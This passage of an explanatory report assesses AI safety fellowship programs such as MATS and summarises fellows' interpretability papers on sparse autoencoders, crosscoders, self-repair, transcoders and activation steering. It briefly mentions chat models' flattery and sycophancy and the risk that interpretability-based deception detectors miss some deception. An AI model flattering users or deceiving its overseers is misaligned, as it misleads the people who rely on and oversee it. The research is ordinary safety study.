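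The unsigned analysis includes a model that uses information from applications to predict which fellows would publish. Given one fellow who had published and one who hadn't, the model ranked the one who had published higher in 72% to 78% of cases, depending on the cohort, compared with 50% for guessing. In the two newest cohorts, the most useful predictor was a score for the applicant's publications before MATS. The author tested the model on the same small groups used to build it, so its real accuracy is probably lower. Still, people who had published before seem more likely to publish again, and some of them might have done so without MATS, in a PhD program or another job.

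Separating a program's effect from the effect of selection requires a comparison with similar people who didn't take part. An evaluation specialist who was new to the field audited 17 AI safety training programs in 2026, including all four discussed here, and found that none had published such a comparison or reported what became of its rejected applicants. Two gave the response rate for the survey behind their results, one published its full cost per outcome, and none had defined its measures of success before a cohort started.

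The specialist used AI to search for the figures and then checked them against the programs' current pages. The audit covers only public evidence, and some programs may have better evidence in private. The published figures aren't enough to tell how much a program helps its fellows publish. Suppose 70% of a program's fellows publish within 18 months. The program has added little if 65% of similar rejected applicants do too, but a great deal if only 10% do.

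### Comparing applicants on either side of the cutoff

The audit's author proposed testing a program's effect by comparing applicants who scored just above its cutoff with those who scored just below. Selection scores are imprecise, so who gets in near the cutoff should be largely a matter of luck, and the two groups should be alike in most other ways. A clear difference in what they do later would then be a sign that the program caused it. Evaluators call this a regression discontinuity design and have used it to study research grants for early-career scientists.

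The comparison could take little work because the programs already have the scores. Eighteen months after the decision, an evaluator would look up who works full-time on AI safety and who has published. Most of this information is in professional profiles and conference proceedings, so the evaluator wouldn't need a survey. Past applicants gave their data for another purpose, so a program would need their consent or another legal basis, and it should not publish individual results. Most cohorts are too small to study alone, so the author suggested pooling several programs.

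The unsigned analysis supports the idea that selection involves a good deal of luck. In three cohorts, scores on a coding test helped predict who got into MATS but had almost no relation to how mentors later rated those fellows. Information from applications explained 8% to 34% of the variation in mentors' ratings, depending on the cohort.

But MATS doesn't have the single cutoff the design needs. According to *MATS fellow selection*, for summer 2026 MATS used a score to decide which applicants in the empirical track, about 600 of them, reached the final stage, and mentors then ranked the ones they wanted. Mentors almost never ranked finalists who scored near the cutoff, so comparing applicants just above it with those just below it would mostly mean comparing two sets of rejected people. A better comparison would be between the last people each stream accepted and the first people on its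 waiting list. MATS put about 63 people on waiting lists that summer, so a study would probably have to combine several cohorts.

Some rejected applicants also join such programs later. MATS encourages them to reapply and says it routinely accepts people who have applied many times. Some applicants Nanda turned down went on to work with other MATS mentors or wrote papers with his help, and others could join LASR Labs or SPAR. Comparing accepted and rejected applicants would then measure how much MATS adds beyond the next-best program. That could help a donor choose between programs, but it would understate what the programs achieve together.

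Another objection, from people who replied to the audit, was that a few exceptional fellows, far above the cutoff, may account for much of a program's value. One person who has worked with ML4Good, which also trains newcomers to AI safety, wrote that it runs its program mostly for the best three of about 15 participants. The audit's author answered that exceptional applicants are also the most likely to succeed without help. Both points are plausible, and a comparison at the cutoff can't show which is right. As the author acknowledged, it would be more useful to a funder deciding whether to pay for 70 places instead of 60 than to one deciding whether a program should exist.

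The audit's author pointed out that when an alumnus gets a job, someone equally good might otherwise have filled it. Something similar can happen with papers. If one fellow had stayed away, the mentor might have given the same project to the next applicant, who might have written much the same paper. Tracking applicants wouldn't reveal this. One would have to ask the mentors which projects they would have dropped without the fellow.

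### What MATS answered

Ryan Kidd of MATS replied to the audit that the program's main goal is to get talented people into AI safety careers as fast as possible, and that this doesn't require MATS to be the sole cause of each person's career. The program deliberately picks the strongest applicants. Kidd argued that they would have gone somewhere better if they could, because MATS pays less and is less prestigious than a job at a leading AI safety organization.

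This is a fair answer to the suggestion that fellows could have taken such a job, but a weaker answer about papers. Someone who preferred MATS to a PhD program or a job in industry may still have been able to publish in either. A fellow's preference for MATS therefore doesn't show how much they would have written otherwise.

Kidd also cited a 2024 survey of MATS alumni in which 78% said their publication "possibly" or "probably" would not have happened without MATS. Seventy-two people responded, 46% of the alumni of the first four programs, which ran from winter 2021–22 to summer 2023. MATS doesn't report "possibly" and "probably" separately, although "possibly" is a much weaker answer. Another 10% said MATS had brought their publication forward by more than six months, and 14% said by one to six months. These groups overlap with the 78% because respondents could choose several kinds of influence.

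Of the respondents, 68% had published alignment research during or after the program, most commonly as posts on the forum LessWrong, so the 78% also isn't mainly about conference papers. Many of those posts plausibly depended on MATS, but we can't tell from the survey whether many NeurIPS papers did too.

The audit's author also noted that 30% of alumni would have taken part without any stipend. People that motivated might well have entered AI safety research on their own. But motivation doesn't replace an experienced mentor, and 72% of the alumni said that mentorship was the most valuable part of the program or a significant part of its value.

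In the discussion that followed, another reader suggested admitting people at random from among the best applicants for one round. Kidd objected that transformative AI may be only a few years away, so even slightly worse selection could have serious consequences. He added that mentors volunteer their time and choose their own fellows, so MATS couldn't assign them people at random. MATS would also learn slowly from an experiment, because its most important results take 6 to 18 months to appear.

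These are serious objections to a randomized trial, but they don't apply to the comparison the audit's author had proposed, which uses past decisions and would leave every mentor's choice unchanged. Kidd said he would like to see an independent evaluator for AI safety programs, though he thought it would be hard to find people with enough technical knowledge to do the work. He also said that Coefficient Giving, the funder formerly called Open Philanthropy, had investigated MATS's impact in detail several times without publishing the results, and that MATS was preparing an updated analysis of its own. ML4Good responded to the audit by publishing an impact assessment it had previously used in a funding application. ML4Good has no comparison group yet but aims to publish one for its next cohort.

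## What did fellows' papers on sparse autoencoders find?

At least five of the fellows' main-conference papers are about sparse autoencoders (SAEs). One was already among the three papers confirmed above, so the confirmed total rises to seven. In 2023, a MATS fellow and his coauthors reported that SAEs could find features that people can understand. Later papers showed that these features were less complete and less reliable than they looked. Two papers from 2025 traced some of these faults to how researchers trained SAEs and presented modified training methods.

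### The objective, with three concepts and two neurons

During training, a computer adjusts an SAE's directions d₁ … dₙ and its rule for choosing their strengths f₁ … fₙ so that this quantity, the loss, becomes as small as possible on average:

L(x) = ‖x − x̂‖² + α(f₁ + f₂ + … + fₙ)

Here x̂ = b + f₁d₁ + … + fₙdₙ is the SAE's reconstruction of the activations x. The double bars stand for length, so the first term, the reconstruction error, is the squared distance between x and x̂. The second term, the sparsity penalty, is the sum of the strengths, which are never negative, multiplied by α, a number the researcher picks. A larger α leads to fewer active features and a worse reconstruction.

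Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues (2023), in *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models*, used this loss without the constant b. They fixed the length of every direction at 1, because otherwise the SAE could lower the penalty by lengthening the directions and shrinking the strengths to match. Their SAE computes each strength by taking the dot product of x and the direction (a measure of how far x points that way), adding a learned offset and replacing any negative result with zero.

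Suppose a layer has two neurons, but the network has to keep track of three concepts: France, music and cooking. It can give each one a direction, 120 degrees apart:

- France: d₁ = (1, 0)
- music: d₂ = (−0.5, 0.87)
- cooking: d₃ = (−0.5, −0.87)

Neither neuron stands for a single concept. The first is positive for France and negative for music and cooking, and the second is positive for music and negative for cooking. Researchers use the term "superposition" for representing more concepts than there are neurons, and it is the usual explanation for why single neurons are so hard to interpret.

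A text about music might produce x = 2d₂, or about (−1, 1.73). The strengths (0, 2, 0) reproduce it exactly, but so do (1, 3, 1), because the three directions add up to zero. Both sets therefore have zero reconstruction error. With α = 0.1, the penalty is 0.2 for the first set and 0.5 for the second, so training leads to the first, which has only one active concept.

The example also shows two weaknesses. First, the penalty shrinks every strength. The loss is slightly lower with a strength of 1.95 than with the correct value of 2, because the reduction in the penalty outweighs the small added error. A concept whose true strength is below 0.05 disappears completely. Second, the SAE can get strengths wrong when concepts occur together. A text about French music might produce x = 2d₁ + 2d₂. With no offsets, the SAE then gives France and music a strength of 1 each, half the correct value, because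 their directions partly cancel. The method therefore depends on most concepts being absent most of the time.

### Can people understand the features?

Cunningham and colleagues asked whether real language models contain directions like these, and whether an SAE can find them. Coauthor Lee Sharkey and two colleagues had already described an early version of the method in a forum post. Hoagy Cunningham credits MATS in the acknowledgments. The group mainly studied Pythia-70M and Pythia-410M, small open models with 70 million and 410 million parameters. One training run took less than an hour on a single graphics processor, which supports the earlier inference that experiments in this field can be quick.

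An SAE can have thousands of features, too many to check by hand, so the group used an automated test that OpenAI researchers had devised. GPT-4 read text fragments on which a feature was highly active and wrote a description of the feature. GPT-3.5 then used the description to predict the feature's activity on other fragments. The feature's score was the correlation between its predicted and real activity.

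On average, SAE features scored higher than single neurons, random directions, and directions from two standard statistical methods, principal component analysis and independent component analysis. The advantage was large in the early layers of Pythia-70M, but by layer 4 independent component analysis did about as well, and in the final layer SAEs were hardly better than the alternatives. Scores also varied a lot between features. Among the first five features in one layer, one that GPT-4 described as the number 5 and some names scored 0.57. Another, described as "actions performed by a subject or object", scored −0.11, which means the description was useless for prediction.

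A second experiment tested whether the features affect the model's predictions. Given a sentence in which Alice and Bob go to the store and Alice gives a snack to someone, the model should continue with "Bob". The researchers ran Pythia-410M on the same sentence with "Vanessa" in place of "Bob", and copied the strengths of a few features from that run into the original run. They needed fewer SAE features than principal components to bring the model's predictions equally close to those for the Vanessa sentence. An SAE trained without the sparsity penalty didn't have this advantage.

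However, the reconstruction lost a good deal of information. When the researchers replaced the activations in layer 2 of Pythia-70M with the SAE's version, the model's perplexity rose from 25 to 40. Perplexity is roughly the number of equally likely next tokens a model is choosing among, so the model's predictions became clearly worse. The method also worked less well on the network's MLP layers, where many features never became active.

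In an appendix, the researchers report that sparsity and accuracy traded off smoothly as they raised α, with no setting that stood out as the right one. They took this as some evidence that there is no single correct way to break activations into sparse features, but said many more experiments would be needed to confirm it.

### Larger SAEs find different features

Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025) did many of those experiments in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*. They asked whether SAEs could find a canonical set of features, meaning one that is unique, complete and atomic (impossible to break into smaller meaningful parts). Some researchers had hoped that a large enough SAE would find such a set, giving interpretability one agreed list of parts for any model. MATS's page on the paper lists co-authors Patrick Leask, Bart Bussmann and Michael Pearce as MATS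 fellows.

The group trained eight SAEs on the same layer of GPT-2 small, with between 768 and 98,304 features. They also used two ready-made SAEs for Gemma 2 2B, an open Google model with about two billion parameters. To compare two SAEs of different sizes, they took each feature in the larger one and looked for the feature in the smaller one with the most similar direction. They measured similarity by the cosine of the angle between the directions, which is 1 if they point the same way and 0 if they are at right angles. For GPT-2, they counted a cosine above 0.7 as a match.

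Researchers compared a sparse autoencoder (SAE) that had 768 features with one that had 1,536, and found that 657 of the larger SAE's features had no match in the smaller one. One of these was active on the phrase "make sure". Adding the unmatched features to the smaller SAE reduced its reconstruction error by almost 10%, so it had been missing information. Adding a matched feature usually made the reconstruction worse, because the SAE then counted the same information twice. The researchers had to swap matched features for their counterparts instead, and they called this process of adding and swapping features stitching.

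SAEs of the same size were much more alike, with 94% of their features matching. So the list of features depends heavily on the SAE's size, which the researcher chooses before training.

Some features in the larger SAEs each resembled several features in the smaller one. The sparsity penalty can explain this. Suppose a model represents colors and shapes separately, with "blue" and "square" at right angles and each at strength 1. If the penalty is α per unit of strength, two separate features incur a penalty of 2α. A single "blue square" feature, pointing halfway between them with a strength of 1.41, gives the same reconstruction with a penalty of only 1.41α. With three colors and three shapes, a small SAE might learn the six basic features, while a larger one has room for all nine combinations and can reduce the penalty by using them.

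To test whether this happens in practice, the group trained a second SAE, called a meta-SAE, on the directions of the first. It rewrote each of the 49,152 directions in one GPT-2 SAE as a sum of about four of its own 2,304 directions. A feature for Albert Einstein split into parts for scientists, famous people, astronomy, Germany, electricity and words starting with a capital E. In a test of 1,000 features, GPT-4o-mini was given descriptions of a feature's parts and picked the right feature from five options 73% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing.

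This is good evidence that many features have meaningful parts, but the parts explained only 55% of the variance in the directions. Even if the Einstein direction is a sum of simpler ones, the model could still use "Einstein" as a unit in its later computations. Leask and colleagues tested only two language models and no very large SAEs. They remained unsure whether canonical units exist, and suggested that researchers try several SAE sizes and use whichever suits the task.

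### How "short" lost its first letter

*A is for Absorption* (Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues, 2024) explains how spelling could end up inside a feature for a particular word, as with the capital E in the feature for Einstein. Its acknowledgments credit LASR Labs, which answers the question left open above about where the paper came from. It is presumably one of the three papers that LASR Labs reports from NeurIPS 2025. It has four joint first authors, the same number as a full LASR team.

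Researchers at Anthropic had already noticed in 2023 that a broad feature in a small SAE often becomes several narrower ones in a larger SAE, which they called feature splitting. This can be harmless. In one SAE, the LASR team found separate features for tokens starting with a lowercase "l" and an uppercase "L", and anyone who wants to find all the L words can use both.

Feature absorption is harder to notice. The broad feature remains and seems to match its label, but on certain words a narrower feature activates in its place.

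The team studied this by asking models for the first letter of a word, which is a good test case because the right answer is always known. They gave Gemma 2 2B a few examples in the prompt, such as "tartan" with T and "mirth" with M, and recorded the activations at the next word. They trained a probe on these activations to recognize each first letter, then looked for the SAE feature most similar to the probe.

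In one SAE with about 16,000 features, feature 6510 seemed to represent "starts with S". Its F1 score, which drops with both false alarms and missed cases, was 0.81 out of 1. But the feature stayed at zero on the word "short", even though the probe detected the S and the model could spell the word. Feature 1085, which responds to variants of "short", was active instead.

Feature 1085, the "short" feature, pointed only slightly in the probe's "starts with S" direction, about a fifth as much as feature 6510. But it activated about five times as strongly on "short" as feature 6510 did on other S words, so it added about as much of the S direction in total. When the researchers set 1085 to zero, the model's preference for the correct letter fell sharply. The effect disappeared when they removed the S component from 1085 before repeating the test. The model was therefore using information about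 the letter that was contained in the "short" feature.

The arithmetic is the same as for the blue square. Separate features for "short" and "starts with S" would incur a penalty of 2α, while one combined feature incurs 1.41α, provided that the "starts with S" feature does not activate on this word. But "blue" and "square" can each appear without the other, whereas "short" always starts with S.

To check that this kind of hierarchy is the cause, the team built an artificial dataset with four known features at right angles to one another. When the features occurred independently, an SAE recovered all four perfectly. When the team made feature 1 occur only with feature 0, the SAE's version of feature 0 did not respond when feature 1 was present. The other two features were unaffected. The team also proved that absorption lowers the loss in this setup.

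For real models, the team defined an absorption rate using the words whose first letter the probe identified correctly. The rate is the share of these words on which all the SAE's features for that letter were inactive while one other feature clearly carried the information. The team found absorption in every language-model SAE they tested, including hundreds that Google DeepMind had published for Gemma 2 2B and some that the team trained on small Qwen and Llama models. The rate was higher in larger and sparser SAEs, and no setting they tried eliminated absorption.

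The team chose the cutoffs for "clearly carried" by looking at examples, so the exact rates are somewhat arbitrary. They are probably also too low, because the definition leaves out cases where several features share the information or where the main feature is only weakened. The measure stops working after layer 17 of Gemma 2 2B, because by then the model has moved the letter information to another position in the text. First letters are only one kind of hierarchy, and it is unknown how often absorption affects features for more abstract concepts.

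The texts on which a feature is most active could all fit the label "starts with S", and someone reading them couldn't tell that the feature fails to activate on "short". Someone who used an SAE feature to detect deceptive behavior could likewise miss certain kinds of deception without knowing it.

### Nested dictionaries

In *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (ICML 2025), Bussmann, Nabeshima and colleagues tried to remove the incentive for absorption. This paper's link to a program is weaker than those of the other four. Its acknowledgments name two funders, Lightspeed Grants and AI Safety Support, but not MATS. MATS lists the paper among its own research, which is enough under the rule used here, and Bussmann had been a MATS fellow on the paper about canonical units.

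The new SAE is named after Russian nesting dolls. Its features have a fixed order, and training requires the first 2,048 to reconstruct the activations as well as they can without the rest. The first 6,144 have to do the same, then the first 14,336, the first 30,720 and finally all 65,536. If x̂ₘ is the reconstruction from the first m features, the main part of the loss is a sum of five errors:

L(x) = ‖x − x̂₂₀₄₈‖² + ‖x − x̂₆₁₄₄‖² + ‖x − x̂₁₄₃₃₆‖² + ‖x − x̂₃₀₇₂₀‖² + ‖x − x̂₆₅₅₃₆‖²

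There is also a small extra term, a standard device to keep features from falling permanently silent.

The word "short" shows why this helps. Suppose "starts with S" is in the first group, "short" is in a later one, and the two directions are at right angles with a strength of 1 each. If the S feature is active on "short", the first group's squared error is 1, because only the "short" part is missing. If the S feature is inactive, both parts are missing and the error is 2. Absorption therefore adds 1 to the loss, while with α = 0.1 it would reduce the penalty by only about 0.06.

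For Gemma 2 2B, the group enforced sparsity with BatchTopK instead of a penalty on feature strengths. Bussmann, Leask and Neel Nanda had presented this method at a NeurIPS workshop in 2024, according to ML Anthology. BatchTopK processes many tokens together, keeps the largest strengths, and sets the others to zero, so that each token has, say, 40 active features on average. This limit creates the same incentive to combine features as a penalty does, because one combined feature uses less of the limit than two separate ones. BatchTopK alone therefore doesn't prevent absorption.

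The first three comparisons below use SAEs with 65,536 features, of which about 40 are active per token. The fourth uses SAEs with 36,864 features.

| Measure | Standard BatchTopK SAE | Matryoshka SAE |
|---|---|---|
| Absorption rate in the first-letter task | 0.49 | 0.05 |
| Features needed to capture one first letter | 3 | 1 |
| Variance in the model's activations explained | 72% | 70% |
| Variance in the SAE's directions explained by a meta-SAE | 55% | 42% |
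| Relative training time | 1 | about 1.5 |

This is a large improvement in absorption for a small loss of accuracy. Fewer features also seem to be combinations of simpler ones (fourth row), although many still are. In other tests, from the benchmark SAEBench, the nested SAEs were better at isolating a single concept so that researchers could remove it. In one test, researchers tried to remove gender from a classifier meant to recognize professions, which had learned to associate nurses with women. Automated interpretability scores were about the same as for standard BatchTopK SAEs.

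In a smaller experiment on a model trained on simple children's stories, an SAE with 300 features had one that responded to female words, including the names "Lily" and "Sue". In an SAE with 1,000 features, the corresponding feature no longer responded to "Lily", which had its own feature. A nested SAE with 25,000 features had both a specific feature for "Lily" and a general feature for female words that also responded to "Lily".

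The pressure that nesting puts on the early features both reduces absorption and makes the reconstructed activations less useful to the model. When the researchers gave the larger dictionaries more weight in the loss, the model's predictions from the reconstructed activations improved, but absorption got worse. With ten nested dictionaries instead of five, absorption fell slightly further, but the reconstruction became much less useful to the model. Researchers still have to choose the group sizes, so nesting doesn't remove the arbitrary choices that Leask and colleagues pointed out.

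The nested SAEs did no better than other kinds on models trained only to play chess and Othello, and somewhat worse when many features were active. The group gave these results less weight because the models are so small. They also acknowledged that most of their evaluation was automated and might not capture how useful the features are to a person investigating a model.

Bussmann and colleagues concluded that shortsighted training objectives caused the faults, and that the faults were not a fundamental barrier to SAEs. The drop from 0.49 to 0.05 strongly supports this for absorption, but other faults may not have such a simple fix. *Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025), a later paper that builds on the method, points out that nesting doesn't guarantee the same useful features from one training run to the next.

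### Which concepts does chat training add?

The sparsity penalty caused a different error in crosscoders, which are tools for comparing two models. Companies usually train a base model to predict text, then train it further to act as a chat assistant. Researchers want to know what the second stage changes, partly because unwanted behavior such as flattery often starts there. This stage is also much shorter than the first, so studying its changes might be easier than studying a whole model.

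A crosscoder, which Anthropic researchers introduced in 2024, is an SAE trained on the base and chat models at once. Each feature has a single strength shared by both models and a separate direction for each model. The directions can have any length, and the penalty on a feature is its strength times the sum of the two lengths. If the base model's direction shrinks to almost zero length, the feature seems to exist only in the chat model. The Anthropic researchers had found a group of such features and suggested that chat training had introduced the concepts they represent.

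Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning*, a NeurIPS 2025 paper that credits MATS, showed that many of these features were artifacts. There were two causes:

- **Complete shrinkage.** A concept may be weaker in the base model than in the chat model. As in the example with music, the penalty can push a weak contribution all the way to zero, and the concept then looks absent from the base model.
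- **Latent decoupling.** (The authors call an SAE's features latents.) The crosscoder may use one feature for a concept in the chat model and different ones for the same concept in the base model. This costs no more penalty than a single shared feature, so training has no reason to avoid it. The researchers found pairs of features, one for each model, that pointed in exactly the same direction.

To detect these errors, they calculated how much of each supposedly chat-only feature would best fit the base model's activations, did the same for the chat model, and divided the first number by the second. A ratio near 0 means the concept is specific to the chat model, and a ratio near 1 means it is equally present in both. They calculated separate ratios for the part of the activations that the crosscoder reconstructs and the part it misses, to tell which error had occurred.

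They tested this on the base and chat versions of Gemma 2 2B. With the original kind of crosscoder, 3,176 features appeared to be chat-only, but most failed the test. They then trained a crosscoder with BatchTopK, which doesn't penalize the lengths of the directions. It also discourages duplicates, because two features for one concept take up two of the limited slots for active features. Most of the new crosscoder's chat-only features passed the test. The researchers saw similar effects in Llama 3 chat models and in models trained further for reasoning and medical knowledge.

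They also tested whether the features matter for behavior by adding chat-only features to the base model's activations, running the result through the chat model's remaining layers, and measuring how far the predictions were from the chat model's own. In the BatchTopK crosscoder, the half of the features that looked most specific to chat closed 50% of the gap near the start of a response, and the other half closed 6%. In the original crosscoder, the same ranking failed to pick out the important features. Ranking its features by the new ratios worked almost as well as BatchTopK, so the original crosscoder had captured the right information, but the first ranking had mislabeled it.

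Many of the remaining features were easy to interpret. One was active when the user stated something false. Another responded strongly to a question about when the model had been scared, and much less to one about when people are scared. Several features were connected with refusing requests. One of these responded to an insulting remark about French people but not to a question about building a bomb, which suggests that the model distinguishes between kinds of objectionable request. About 40% of the chat-only features were active mainly on the formatting markers that separate a user's message from the reply.

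Even with all its features, the crosscoder closed 78% of the gap near the start of a response but only 59% over full responses. Over full responses, the part of the activations it failed to reconstruct carried at least as much information about chat behavior as the part it captured. The researchers also couldn't tell whether chat training had created a concept or had only changed when an existing one becomes active, which leaves the original question about new concepts partly unanswered. They looked mostly at small models and at a single middle layer. They also noted that their ratios might work with other kinds of SAE, in which case a crosscoder might not be necessary.

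### What remains unsettled

It is now fairly certain that SAEs find many directions that people can interpret and that affect a model's output. But a feature's label can clearly be inaccurate, and the set of features clearly depends on the training method. Two of the faults, absorption and features that wrongly appear to be chat-only, were largely avoidable.

These conclusions come from a small circle of researchers. Nanda co-wrote three of the papers, and Sharkey, Bussmann and Joseph Bloom each co-wrote two. The overlap probably helped each group build quickly on the last, and the later papers often criticized earlier work. But it also means that the papers used many of the same tools and models. Four of the five studied Gemma 2 2B, and the results may not carry over to models hundreds of times larger.

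The information that SAEs leave out is a more serious problem. In 2023, losing it raised a small model's perplexity from 25 to 40, and even the better SAEs of 2025 left more than a quarter of the variance in Gemma's activations unexplained. Nobody knows how much of the missing information is noise and how much is concepts that a sparse sum can't express, so researchers can't yet treat an SAE's features as a complete list of what a model represents.

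The papers also mostly compared SAEs with one another or with older ways of finding directions. Chanin and colleagues did include ordinary probes in the first-letter task, and no SAE matched the probes. In February 2026, *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* examined the more basic question of whether SAEs beat random baselines.

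## What did fellows' papers on circuits and steering find?

Knowing which concepts a model represents doesn't explain how it computes with them. In papers on circuits, researchers try to follow a computation from one component of the model to the next. In papers on steering, they test whether adding a vector to the activations changes what the model does.

Two of the papers below raise the number of confirmed main-conference papers from seven to nine. *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (Rushing and Nanda, 2024) appeared at ICML 2024 and was partly supported by MATS, according to its acknowledgments. *Do I Know This Entity?* (Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues, 2024) was a MATS project and appeared at ICLR 2025. The transcoder paper from NeurIPS 2024 was already in the count. Dunefsky's forum post confirms that it came from the winter 2023–24 cohort, as its dates had suggested. The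 work was part of Nanda's stream that winter and of the extension phase.

*Steering Llama 2 via Contrastive Activation Addition* (Panickssery, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2023) has six authors, four of whom MATS lists as fellows. It isn't included in the count because it appeared at the 2024 meeting of the Association for Computational Linguistics (ACL), which is not one of the three conferences.

### When the rest of the model compensates

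To find out what a component does, researchers often remove it and measure how much worse the model's predictions become. This is called ablation. It works best if the rest of the model carries on as before, but earlier studies had found later components compensating for the missing one. Those studies had looked at narrow tasks or removed whole layers. Rushing and Nanda asked whether the same thing happens on ordinary text when only one attention head is missing. (An attention head is a component that moves information from one token to another, and each layer has several.)

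A language model gives every possible next token a score, called a logit, and then turns the scores into probabilities. The logit of the correct token is roughly a sum of contributions from all the components. A head's own contribution to it is the head's direct effect. Rushing and Nanda ablated a head by replacing its output with its output on unrelated text. If nothing else in the model changed, the logit would change by exactly as much as the direct effect. They called the difference self-repair:

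self-repair = change in logit − change in direct effect

Suppose a head adds 0.5 to the correct token's logit. Ablating the head brings its direct effect close to zero, a change of about −0.5. If the logit falls by only 0.2, the self-repair is about −0.2 − (−0.5) = 0.3.

They ran this on a million tokens with Pythia-1B, an open model with a billion parameters, and also tested other Pythia models, GPT-2 and Llama-7B. For each head, they looked at the 2% of tokens on which its direct effect was largest. The models partly compensated for the loss of many individual heads in the later layers. The amount of compensation varied enormously between tokens, even for the same head. Sometimes the models overcompensated and predicted the token better without the head.

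Some of this compensation happens without any other component taking over the job. Before a model computes its logits, a step called LayerNorm divides the activations by a number S, which is proportional to their length. A head's output often points in much the same direction as the rest of the activations, so removing it makes them shorter. The model then divides by a smaller number S′, which enlarges everything that is left. For a head with no other components after it, the result is:

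change in logit = (S/S′ − 1) × original logit + (S/S′) × change in direct effect

With a ratio of 1.02, an original logit of 10 and a direct effect of 0.5, the first term is 0.2 and the second is −0.51. Removing the head therefore lowers the logit by 0.31 instead of 0.5, even though no other component's output has changed in response.

Rushing and Nanda estimated that this rescaling makes up for an average of around 30% of a head's direct effect across many layers. The data were so noisy that they had to limit each token's value to between 0% and 100% before averaging, and they warned against treating the number as precise. They also sometimes described it as 30% of the self-repair, which is a different quantity.

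Another part of self-repair comes from neurons that normally counteract the head. Suppose the head adds 1 to a logit, and a later neuron responds by subtracting 0.7. Without the head, the neuron stops subtracting, so the logit falls by only 0.3. A few neurons can account for a lot of the repair. In Llama-7B, which has 11,008 neurons in each layer, a single neuron made up for at least 10% of one head's direct effect in over 40% of the cases studied. But it wasn't always the same neuron. In Pythia-160M, no neuron was among the ten strongest repairers on more than 16% of the tokens examined.

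Self-repair makes causal claims harder to interpret. If removing a head barely changes the output, the head may be unimportant, or the model may have compensated for its absence. Rushing and Nanda doubted that a fully repaired head has one "true effect". They thought self-repair did limited harm to circuit research, though, because a circuit only has to include the important components. A few components matter far more than the rest, so partial repair usually won't hide them. Borderline components could still be wrongly included or left out.

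They also warned that ablation can put a model into internal states that no real text would produce. Replacing a head's output with zeros changes the length of the activations the most, so they suggested either avoiding this method or holding S fixed during the ablation.

The two researchers had first assumed that models repaired themselves "intentionally", but the LayerNorm result made them doubt it. They discussed another explanation, in which several heads can do the same job and a later head does it only if an earlier one hasn't. Some heads became weaker when they received their own output as input, as this explanation predicts. But some basic kinds of head didn't seem to be repaired, so the question remained open. The measurements also covered only what heads contribute directly to the next token, though many heads mainly pass information to later components.

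### A readable substitute for part of a layer

Ablation can show that a component matters without showing what it computes. MLPs, which process each token separately in every layer of a language model, are especially hard to interpret. Researchers can use SAEs to find features before and after an MLP, but each feature usually depends on very many neurons. A circuit traced through those neurons is either too large to understand or valid only for the text used to trace it.

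Dunefsky and colleagues trained a substitute for the MLP. Their transcoder has a large set of features with few active at a time, like an SAE, but it learns to predict what comes out of the MLP from what goes in. If TC(x) is the transcoder's output for the input x, training minimizes:

L(x) = ‖MLP(x) − TC(x)‖² + λ(f₁ + f₂ + … + fₙ)

The f's are again the features' strengths, and the second term is the sparsity penalty from SAE training, with λ in place of α. Other researchers had proposed transcoders, but Dunefsky and colleagues were the first to evaluate them rigorously.

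Each transcoder feature has a reading direction, which determines how strongly it responds to incoming activations, and a writing direction, which it adds to the output. The contribution of feature i to feature j in a later layer is then:

contribution = fᵢ × (wᵢ · rⱼ)

Here wᵢ is the writing direction of the earlier feature and rⱼ is the reading direction of the later one. Their dot product is the same for every text, so researchers can calculate it from the transcoders alone. If it is 0.5, the earlier feature contributes 1 to the later one when its strength is 2 and nothing when it is inactive. The formula separates what is always true of the model from what happens on a particular text, which is hard to do with an ordinary MLP.

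Researchers trace a circuit by starting with one feature, calculating which earlier features contribute most to it, and repeating the process for those. Dunefsky and colleagues tested the method by trying to identify what features in GPT-2 small represented without reading the texts that activated them. For one feature, the strongest connections led back to a semicolon at the current token and to parts of an academic citation before it. They guessed that the feature responded to semicolons inside citations, as in "(Smith, 1990; Jones, 1995)", and confirmed this when they read the texts.

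This is a stronger test than labeling a feature from its most active examples, because the guess could have turned out wrong. The group also reexamined a previously studied circuit that GPT-2 small uses to complete sentences such as "The war lasted from 1737 to the year 17" with a number above 37. Using the transcoders, they found new detail on how the MLPs raise the probability of later years.

On three models with up to 1.4 billion parameters, transcoders did at least as well as SAEs on sparsity, faithfulness to the original model and how easily people could understand the features. But a transcoder only approximates the MLP, so a circuit found in it may differ from the one the model uses. The method also takes as given which tokens each attention head draws information from, and doesn't explain how the head selects them.

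### Software from the Anthropic fellows

Two Anthropic fellows, Michael Hanna and Mateusz Piotrowski, helped make this kind of tracing available to anyone with an open model. They wrote a free library that draws attribution graphs, which are diagrams of how the features active on a prompt contribute to one another and to the answer. Anthropic had introduced these graphs shortly before, according to its *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* (2025). Emmanuel Ameisen and Jack Lindsey mentored the fellows.

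A researcher enters a prompt, looks at the graph and forms a hypothesis, for example that the model identifies a city's state before naming the state's capital. The researcher can then change the strength of the "state" feature and see whether the answer changes as expected. This test is needed because, as Anthropic acknowledges, the graph only partially shows the model's steps. Anthropic used the tools to study multi-step reasoning and multilingual representations in two small models, Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 1B.

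The library's graphs for Gemma use transcoders from GemmaScope, Google DeepMind's collection for its own models. Decode Research, a nonprofit co-founded by a summer 2024 MATS fellow, put the tools on its website Neuronpedia. Visitors can generate graphs there on demand, according to *Circuit Tracer + New Auto-Interp Method* (Lin, 2025).

Others have kept extending the tools. Lin (2025) reported in *Collaborating on Circuits, New Graph Features, and a Fellowship Opportunity* that by August 2025, visitors to the site could steer a model from its graph and trace a larger model, Qwen3 4B. Researchers from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and three smaller organizations also published a joint post on the state of circuit research. In 2026, Neuronpedia announced that the library could use transcoders trained at Meta, and listed an outside project to find recurring patterns in attribution graphs.

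Interpretability researchers account for most of this use. One exception is *Transcoder-based Circuit Analysis for Interpretable Single-Cell Foundation Models* (2025), which applies the method to models trained on data from individual biological cells. Software like this may be among the programs' more widely used results, but a count of conference papers doesn't include it.

### Steering with pairs of answers

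Panickssery and colleagues wanted to change a chat model's behavior without retraining it. An earlier method calculated a steering vector from a single pair of prompts, but it didn't work consistently, and its creators had tested it only on GPT-2 XL. The new method, contrastive activation addition, averages over hundreds of pairs. For sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what they want to hear, it works like this:

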